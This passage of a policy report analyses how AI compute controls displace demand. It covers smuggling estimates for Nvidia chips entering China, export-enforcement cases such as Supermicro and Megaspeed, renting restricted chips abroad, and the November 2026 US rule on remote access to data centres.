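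Many of the evaluations were too poorly designed to show whether crime had moved, and a few reported displacement without giving any data. Evaluations also miss some displacement because offenders go to places that share no data or switch to offences that victims rarely report. Displacement would be even harder to measure for compute, because a refused developer's best options are smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

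One of the examples collected by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing is fairly close to a registration requirement. Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, and cheque fraud fell sharply without evidence that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes. In a London district where street closures and heavy policing disrupted prostitution, many of the women gave it up because they had only done it as an easy way to make money.

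Whether people respond to a control by going elsewhere depends largely on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives and how near those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter won't cross town because one supermarket has installed alarms, but a professional thief might. A company that wants 20,000 chips is much more like the professional. It plans months ahead, employs people who know the market and can use a data centre abroad remotely. The findings on crime are therefore good evidence that displacement isn't always total, but they probably understate how much to expect from large developers. They may apply better to someone who would have rented a lot of compute on impulse but now has to fill in a form first.

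### The argument that registration only moves demand

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if a government restricts access to AI and offers no supervised alternative, activity moves from places that auditors can partly inspect to places with almost no oversight. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips using false shipping papers. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using banned AI tools.

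Both examples show that some people evade a ban, but not how many others gave up, so they can't establish a displacement rate, let alone one near 100%. Gomes himself expects less displacement where refused users have an alternative such as a monitored and subsidised cloud.

To show that registration only moves demand, one has to defend four premises:

1. Refused users will pay more to get compute elsewhere.
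2. Another channel has enough compute for them.
3. That compute serves the same purpose.
4. The authorities detect too little of this to matter.

All four conditions have to hold for nearly all of the refused demand. If each held for 90% of it, independently of the others, the displacement rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. But they aren't independent. A developer rich enough to pay more can probably also find a supplier and hide the deal, which would push the rate towards 90%.

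Some refused users would certainly pay more for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations at no less than $100 million in 2024. An 80% mark-up would add $80 million, which would put off many companies that could have afforded the original price. Some of those who could pay also have a reason not to. Belfield points out that countries have an incentive to join a system of controls to keep their access to the best chips. Similarly, a developer that hopes for approval next year could lose that chance if it is caught with smuggled hardware, but this would not deter a developer that will never get approval.

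**Finding capacity.** Outsiders don't know where many AI chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which leaves around a million, or 50 times what a company would need for a training run on 20,000 chips. But most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary work for owners who have never announced them, and aren't for sale. A buyer would have to collect thousands of them in one place with enough electricity, during a shortage.

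Renting avoids most of these difficulties, so this premise is much stronger where a rule leaves foreign data centres open. Governments can also affect how much capacity is available. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them to the cloud, because chips spread over many small owners are hard to track.

A rented H100 does the same calculations as one the user owns, but other replacements are worse. For example, Sastry and colleagues think someone might train a model on many linked gaming processors, with some loss of performance. They admit that this loss may not deter a motivated developer. Belfield accepts that controls also encourage people to develop their own chips and training methods that need less compute.

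The best reply to the claim that controls only move demand is that they can also delay developers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it does. If a developer eventually gets all of its compute elsewhere, the displacement rate is 100%, even if the rule delayed the developer by a year. The value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses the time, for instance to build defences against what the developer will make.

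Whether an unregistered site escapes detection depends heavily on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that investigators can't completely rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that such a site would be difficult to conceal. Smaller sites are easier to hide, so a low registration threshold creates more undetected violations.

However, detection doesn't have to be frequent to have an effect. A smuggler who loses one shipment in four has to sell the other three at a third above cost to break even, before adding anything for false papers or the risk of prison. Buyers pay that higher price even if they never come near an investigator. Patchy enforcement can therefore reduce unauthorised use if it raises smugglers' prices above what some refused users are willing to pay.

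### A simple price model

Suppose a unit of compute costs 1 from a registered supplier and 1.8 from an unregistered one. Each refused user wants one unit, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between 1 and 3. The users who would pay less than 1.8 give up. They make up 40% of the total (0.8 divided by 2), and the other 60% switch to the unregistered supplier.

If better enforcement raises the unregistered price to 2.4, then 70% give up and 30% switch. For any unregistered price c between 1 and 3:

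displacement rate = (3 − c) ÷ 2

Every increase of 0.1 in the unregistered price lowers the displacement rate by five percentage points. The unregistered channel may also have too little compute for everyone who wants to switch. If it can serve only 30% of refused users, they bid the price up to 2.4, which has the same effect as better enforcement.

The users who remain are the ones who value compute most. Before the rule, the most a user would pay was 2 on average. That average rises to 2.4 among those who still buy at a price of 1.8, and to 2.7 among those who still buy at 2.4.

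| Unregistered price | Users who give up | Users who switch | Average value to those who switch | Share of the original total value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 40% | 60% | 2.4 | 72% |
| 2.4 | 70% | 30% | 2.7 | about 40% |

A rule that cuts use by 40% therefore removes only 28% of what the use was worth to users. The gap widens if the users who value compute most also want more of it. Suppose the top tenth of users each want ten units and everyone else still wants one. At a price of 2.4, 70% of users still give up, but the remaining 30% account for 63% of the compute that was refused. A few AI developers use an enormous amount of compute, so counting users could make a rule look far more effective than it is.

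These prices are invented, and real valuations are surely less evenly spread. But the main result, that a higher price always drives out the people who value computing power least, doesn't depend on these details.

The users willing to pay most for computing power are not necessarily the most dangerous. A company may pay a high price because millions of customers want its harmless product, while a group that wants to do harm may have very little money. If danger is unrelated to willingness to pay, a rule that cuts use by 40% also cuts dangerous use by about 40%. A state-funded military programme is the worrying case because it may be both dangerous and almost indifferent to price. Criminals who run only a few copies of a downloaded model are a separate problem, since they would fall below most registration thresholds whatever the price.

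Suppose that 5% of refused users are dangerous and that all of them would pay more than 2.4. The rule makes 70% of refused users give up but stops none of the dangerous ones. Dangerous users now make up about 17% of the unregistered market instead of 5%, so investigators would have fewer harmless customers to sort through. But they would first have to find that market, whereas a registered cloud provider would have had its customers' names on file.

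## Chips diverted from approved buyers

A developer that can't buy AI chips may be able to get them from a company that can. Researchers have tried three times to estimate how much compute this diversion has brought into China, and court cases show how some of the chips got past the checks.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI compute in China and roughly 3% of the world's, about as much as the American developer xAI (now SpaceXAI) had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

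Epoch AI counted smuggled chips in two ways, by diversions from legal supply chains and by resales in China. The two counts should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of which come from two cases. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (about 141,000), and the other involves chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported but Nvidia didn't find in Megaspeed's data centres (about 111,000). Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

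Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute depends most on its allowance for unnoticed smuggling. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of the smuggled compute, but allows for anything from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%). It based the 25% partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier deals.

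A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on this one number. Take three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the smaller cases, which makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Then take off 20% for inaccurate reporting, as Epoch AI does in its central case, and divide by the detection rate:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The estimate is 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10% and 190,000 if it is 80%. Epoch AI's own simulation of the diversion route gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly that whole range.

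A detection rate of 25% means that three chips went unnoticed for every one in a known case. Since two cases dominate the known total, the unnoticed chips would require about six more schemes of that size, or a very large number of small ones. Huge schemes are presumably harder to hide, which suggests a higher detection rate and a lower total. But cases can also stay secret for a long time. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspicious buyer long before prosecutors made the case public. In late 2026, US authorities arrested a Californian man whom they accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. That is more than any diversion case on Epoch AI's list except the two largest.

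The resale count starts with the number of Chinese dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 and spoke to 25 of them, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips in a normal year. For 2024, multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are very unlikely, but they show that a dealer count is of little use without sales figures. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers because the user arranges the import. The resale count gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

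Epoch AI's final figure averages simulated results from the two routes, with more weight on diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both routes produce a few very high results, and averaging these in raises the median. The combined interval is narrower than either route's own interval. That is justified only if the errors in the two routes are independent, but the routes share five cases and much of the same journalism, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

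### Two earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first serious attempt to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number at about 140,000 in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that re-export small lots, and front companies that run a real cloud business and re-export part of what they buy. As a rough check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed would imply about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

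Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, then used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
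| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), with CNAS for 2024 | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates are closer when measured by the number of chips. For 2025, ChinaTalk estimates 216,000 and Epoch AI 280,000. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because it estimates that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and it counts each B200 as roughly two and a half H100s.

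ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so the three estimates could agree and still all be wrong in the same direction. But they all put the number of diverted chips far above zero and show that it grew in 2025.

### Which checks failed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers with restricted chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan who was then a fugitive; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors value the servers at about $2.5 billion. They allege that the company that bought them could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They say $510 million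 worth arrived there in April and May 2025, but give no specific figure for other periods.

If that is right, the check on the stated end user failed first. Someone could have compared the size of the orders with the size of the buyer's data centres. A later inspection also failed, in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to look at the servers and was shown dummies. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China.

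Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with the three who are. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

In Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department investigated the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cites, and the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty. The weak point was the export declaration, which the smugglers falsified. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case, the number that reached China according to the plea agreement. At $25,000 each, they would have cost about $44 million. The $160 million also includes attempted exports, and dollar figures in smuggling cases can easily exaggerate how much compute arrived.

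It is much less clear whether any of Megaspeed's chips were diverted. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has shown this publicly. Some may have been in storage. US officials had found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a press report that Senator Cotton's office summarised in October 2025. Epoch AI therefore considers it possible that any number from zero to 50,000 reached China.

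In a statement on 17 November 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) said that the Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It announced no charges in the statement.

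Being on Nvidia's list may not have stopped the supply of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission. Nvidia had also said in December 2025 that its own review found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules.

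In late November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, so it will normally refuse licences to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing will have little effect because the chips come from factories in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate US rule covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

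On 1 December, Reuters reported on internal records of Megaspeed deals worth $13.3 billion. That sum includes deposits and loans as well as hardware, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears often in the records. However, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals*, the records contain no evidence that hardware went to China. Megaspeed's business was renting out compute, so the missing chips could be serving Chinese customers from elsewhere in Asia. In that case, Epoch AI's smuggling total would be too high, but the chips would still have been displaced.

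Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia about Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers. They regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

Buyers can also resell chips after passing an inspection, which only shows where the chips are on that day. A Chinese broker who called himself William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 as smuggled.

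These buyers could buy because of the country they were in and because a supplier accepted their papers, though none was on an approved list in the strict sense. A government that vetted each buyer might have turned some away. Since two buyers account for most of the alleged diversion, closer and repeated checks on a few large customers might prevent much of it. But the Megaspeed case suggests that such checks can be slow and inconclusive. Investigators had the seller's records and had visited the company, but by early December 2026, about two years after they began, they had not announced a charge.

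### Small purchases by Chinese universities

Most of these cases concern thousands of chips, with little evidence of who finally used them. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined the final buyers. In Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a small part of a larger contract, and the sellers had no known authorisation to deal in Nvidia products. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. The report also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

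These numbers are much smaller than Epoch AI's. C4ADS counts only chips that the documents name, so C4ADS is surely right that the true total is higher, but its data can't show how much higher. A purchase contract also doesn't show when the chips entered China. One institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia model that exporters could legally send to China until October 2022. One of the four examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) is a tender that had not yet led to a contract.

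The records are more useful for thinking about thresholds. Four A100s have less computing power than two H100s. Scher and colleagues propose a registration threshold of only 16 H100-equivalents, but a laboratory that needs only four A100s would still not have to register, even if it works for the military.

### The H20 licence requirement of 2025

Researchers can learn more about displacement from a sudden rule change than from a count of smuggled chips, because they can compare the months before and after. The best candidate is the change in rules for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and relaxed the restriction in July. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of restricted AI chips into China in the months between.

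Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since the chip's introduction in 2024, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. If that took five quarters, they were buying about $3.6 billion worth, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, each quarter. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of smuggled chips into about 24,000 chips, mostly B200s, which also come to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips therefore matched everything Chinese buyers had lost in H100-equivalents, but little more than a quarter of it in dollars. The dollar comparison may better reflect the H20's value, because H100-equivalents don't count its extra memory.

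Neither percentage is a displacement rate, because smuggling was already going on before April. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 52,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally in the last quarter of 2024. The Financial Times's figure is lower, but it wasn't meant to be a full count, so it doesn't show whether smuggling fell or rose. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 don't show this either, because Epoch AI relied on the same newspaper report to assume that dealers could sell more during those months.

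The B200 makes the comparison even harder because it became available to smugglers at about the time the H20 restriction began. Nobody could legally sell it to China before or after the restriction. Some buyers would have wanted this much faster chip even without the H20 restriction. Others may have stocked up on H20s before April and needed no more chips for a few months.

The relaxation in July should have provided a second test. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, which suggests at least some buyers had been using them in place of H20s. But China then restricted H20 imports, so legal sales did not resume as expected, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether smuggling picked up again.

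The episode is still good evidence that buyers cut off by controls can find enough compute elsewhere, which the argument that controls merely move demand depends on. Chinese dealers supplied at least $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. A list of approved developers might cause a similar surge in dealers' sales if it suddenly cut off customers who already had money, staff and data centres waiting. The surge would probably be smaller if dealers risked prison in their own country.

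### How much of the shortfall smuggling replaced

A displacement rate for China depends on how much compute the country would have had without the controls. The calculation below uses two guesses for that amount, so it is only illustrative.

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the whole stock is about 22 million. Epoch AI also puts the known allegations, nearly 300,000, at a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which must therefore be about 1.2 million. Suppose that China would have held 10% of the world's stock without the controls. That is 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 1 million more than it got by legal means, and smuggling replaced 66% of the shortfall:

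660,000 ÷ (2,200,000 − 1,200,000) = 66%

| China's share of world compute without controls | Shortfall before smuggling | Replaced by smuggled chips | With the ends of Epoch AI's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% | 29% to 160% |
| 15% | 2.1 million | 31% | 14% to 76% |

A rate of 160% would mean that China ended up with more compute than it would have had without any controls. That is hard to believe, so if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the assumption that China would have held 10% of the world's compute without controls must be too low. At Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, China held about 8.5% at the end of 2025, so the 10% assumption implies that the controls reduced its share by only 1.5 percentage points.

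The calculation leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including it would raise both rates. The calculation also assumes that all of China's own chips would have existed anyway, although Chinese companies make and buy some of them only because they can't get Nvidia's. Suppose that this is true of 400,000 of the 1.2 million. Those chips would then count as replacements, like the smuggled ones, and the shortfall would also be 400,000 larger. The rates would rise from 66% to 76% and from 31% to 42%. The 400,000 is invented, but any positive number would raise the rates in these two cases.

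Two other omissions have the opposite effect. The calculation counts chips rather than how much they are used, and some smuggled chips are probably sitting in boxes or running badly without the manufacturer's support. It also ignores any delay before the chips arrived.

### Large leakage and a large reduction

On the 15% assumption, smuggling supplied a third of China's compute, but the controls still left China with 1.4 million fewer H100-equivalents than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of about 44%. On the 10% assumption, the reduction is only about 15%. The amount of compute that reached China matters most for judging whether the country can train a leading model, while the reduction matters more for judging whether the controls are worth having.

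Resale prices are some evidence that the difference is substantial. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its records show that buyers paid $103 million for one order of hardware with a list value of about $50 million, and $230 million for another with a list value of $180 million. If chips could cross the border freely, dealers would undercut one another until the markup was little more than the cost of shipping.

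However, the mark-up doesn't show how many buyers gave up. The simple price model above, which uses invented valuations, gives a displacement rate of 75% at a price of 1.5 and 50% at a price of 2. Real buyers may be willing to pay much more or much less than the model assumes. The mark-up also attracts smugglers. CNAS estimates that three reported deals made about $140 million in profit, more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

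Some prices do not point to scarcity. Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to the headline of a September 2024 Financial Times article cited by CNAS. That would be surprising if China had a severe shortage of compute. Compute may have been plentiful at the time, or some owners may have had chips but few customers. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about inferring scarcity from resale prices alone.

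Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, also found evidence of both scarcity and leakage in more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Restricted Nvidia chips continued to appear in the records for years, and Costello concludes that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not stop the military from getting the chips. The price model would predict roughly this outcome for a buyer that hardly cares about price.

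## Renting restricted chips through data centres abroad

Renting restricted chips in another country is easier than smuggling them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia or Japan and use Nvidia's newest chips remotely from Shanghai. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get round the controls on physical chips.

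### Why renting was lawful

US export rules mostly apply when goods move or change hands. A supplier may need a licence to send a chip abroad, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to hand it to someone else within a foreign country. Renting took two steps, and neither seemed to need a licence. First, a server maker sold chips to an operator that had no Chinese parent company and was based in Malaysia, which was not a restricted destination. Then the operator sold a Chinese customer time on the chips, which stayed in Malaysia while only data crossed the border.

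BIS had approved the second step, selling computing capacity, long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. It advised in January 2009 that such sales fell outside the export rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export if the foreigner couldn't download it.

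That reasoning fits AI training poorly, because a customer who trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and run the model in their own country. The most valuable product of the chips therefore does cross the border. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, but BIS never enforced it.

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. So a Chinese company's Singapore office couldn't lawfully buy a rack of B200s unless the supplier had a licence, but it could rent the same rack from a Singaporean owner.

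Renting did carry some legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers to watch for cloud providers that trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq. But the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### The known deals

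Chinese companies began renting soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

Later deals were much larger. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai company INF Tech had obtained the use of about 2,300 chips in Indonesia from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Financial Times reported that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had gained access to 15,000 B200s in Japan through a $1.2 billion deal. It also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in South-East Asian data centres. These reports suggest that renting abroad was normal among China's largest developers, though they don't show how much compute the developers used.

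Through only two contracts, INF Tech and Tencent together had access to the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s, if each Blackwell chip is counted as two and a half H100s. That is roughly a fifteenth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

There seems to be no reliable total for restricted chips rented through data centres abroad. Even Malaysia's investment and trade ministry had no details of local data centres' customers in China when the new US rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

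The earlier calculation of how much of China's shortfall smuggling replaced left out rented compute, for which there is no total. Including it could raise the share replaced considerably. If China would have had 10% of the world's compute without the controls, every 100,000 H100-equivalents rented abroad would add ten percentage points to that share. If China would have had 15%, they would add about five. The INF Tech and Tencent deals alone would add about four points in the first case and two in the second.

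Some of this renting would happen abroad under any rules, however, because ByteDance has a huge number of users outside China and would want some servers near them.

Trade figures also can't show how much Chinese demand has moved to data centres abroad, because imports include chips that smugglers later took to China and chips that American companies installed for themselves. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China fell, which is consistent with such a move. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says that mostly Western companies run the country's largest data centres and use them mainly for their own needs. He has an interest in playing down Chinese demand, but Chinese and Western demand may each explain part of the rise.

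For a large developer, renting has advantages over smuggling. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 a chip, which presumably covers the building, electricity and staff as well as the hardware. The buyer of a smuggled chip pays well above the manufacturer's price for the hardware alone and still has to arrange the rest. Smuggling probably continued alongside renting because some users, such as military laboratories, don't want their data on a foreign company's machines.

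### What the rule of November 2026 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to close the rental route by controlling the supply of chips to foreign data centres. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

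The National Law Review puts the threshold at 758 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so far fewer of them are enough:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 334 B200s

Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks are enough to exceed the threshold. At the power draw of the Amazon cluster described earlier, 758 H100s would need about one megawatt. BIS's guidance of May 2025 asked exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

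A company that stayed just under the threshold could still train smaller models, but it could not compete to train the largest ones. At top speed, 758 H100s would take about ten months to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations that Belfield attributes to GPT-4's training run, and more than four years to perform 10^26.

**Linked data centres.** The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's covered customers together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would put the operator over it. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three independent operators without putting any of them over. To limit such splitting, BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if only software connects them. This should cover a single training run spread over several sites, but it may not cover separate jobs. An operator also can't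 easily find out what its customer is doing on a competitor's machines.

A supplier must obtain the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

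If a data centre with chips already installed starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Existing providers that continue without a licence after their 90 days "face future export restrictions".

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for compute that a customer uses only to rank or suggest products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Online shops and social media companies such as ByteDance could benefit. The exemption doesn't cover systems that include generative models, as The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out. This exemption is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model.

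A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the data centre plans to do with them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with an American parent company don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to WilmerHale, the limit on renting has no such exception. Amazon could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to rent 1,000 H100s to Tencent.

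Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that requires a licence, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. That exception is the closest thing in the rule to an approved list.

### The known deals against the threshold

The INF Tech and Tencent deals are both far above the new limit. The table adds two invented customers from earlier sections for comparison.

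| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting in Malaysia (invented) | 1,000 H100s | 16 million | 1.3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| New company planning a 10^26 run (invented) | 20,000 H100s | 317 million | 26 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

At top speed, Tencent's chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over a month. To rent the same computing power without a licence, Tencent would need about 45 separate data centres, each just below the threshold and none linked to another. This would be very awkward for training, though less so for answering users' questions. The Chinese universities that C4ADS found buying chips a few at a time could rent as many as they bought without coming near the threshold.

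Japan isn't one of the five countries, so a Japanese data centre can still receive new chips without the extra destination licence, but it would need a licence under the rental rule to serve Tencent on this scale.

BIS claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal, which complicates matters for existing providers. It interprets "for an entity" in the 2023 rule as including a data centre's main remote user. Companies that broke the rule under this interpretation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deals contestable. Whether INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals broke the rule would depend partly on how much of each data centre's compute they used.

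The claim may also discourage operators from applying for licences under the new rule. An applicant must tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and BIS may treat them as evidence of an earlier violation. Some operators will prefer to end the contracts without telling anyone, and a few may hide them. A registration requirement that offered an amnesty for earlier use would probably bring in more honest applications.

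### Whether governments should control rented compute

Supporters of the new controls say the old ones were inconsistent. They point out that a Chinese company couldn't freely buy a single B200 but could rent 15,000, and that a model trained in Japan is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. BIS made a similar argument when it released the rule, saying it would bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

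The inconsistency is real, but a provider can cut off access to a rented chip the same day, while a chip in China keeps working whatever the US government decides. Some critics of cloud controls therefore want to preserve rented access. If customers move to smuggled or Chinese chips, the United States loses this leverage and any information the provider could have shared about them.

In practice, governments seem to have had little of the visibility that critics want to keep. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that Malaysian data centres hadn't previously had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some rent out only space and power for other companies' servers, so they may not know who the final user is. BIS could obtain this information by licensing some rentals on condition that the provider reports what the customer does.

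Cloud companies also object to the work involved. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that controls on remote access would require closer investigation of customers and records of individual transactions. Egan and Heim argued in reply to this kind of complaint that very few customers rent enough compute to need a full check. Their argument is weaker for the November rule, because its threshold seems to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. An operator therefore has to identify even the small ones to be sure that the total is low enough.

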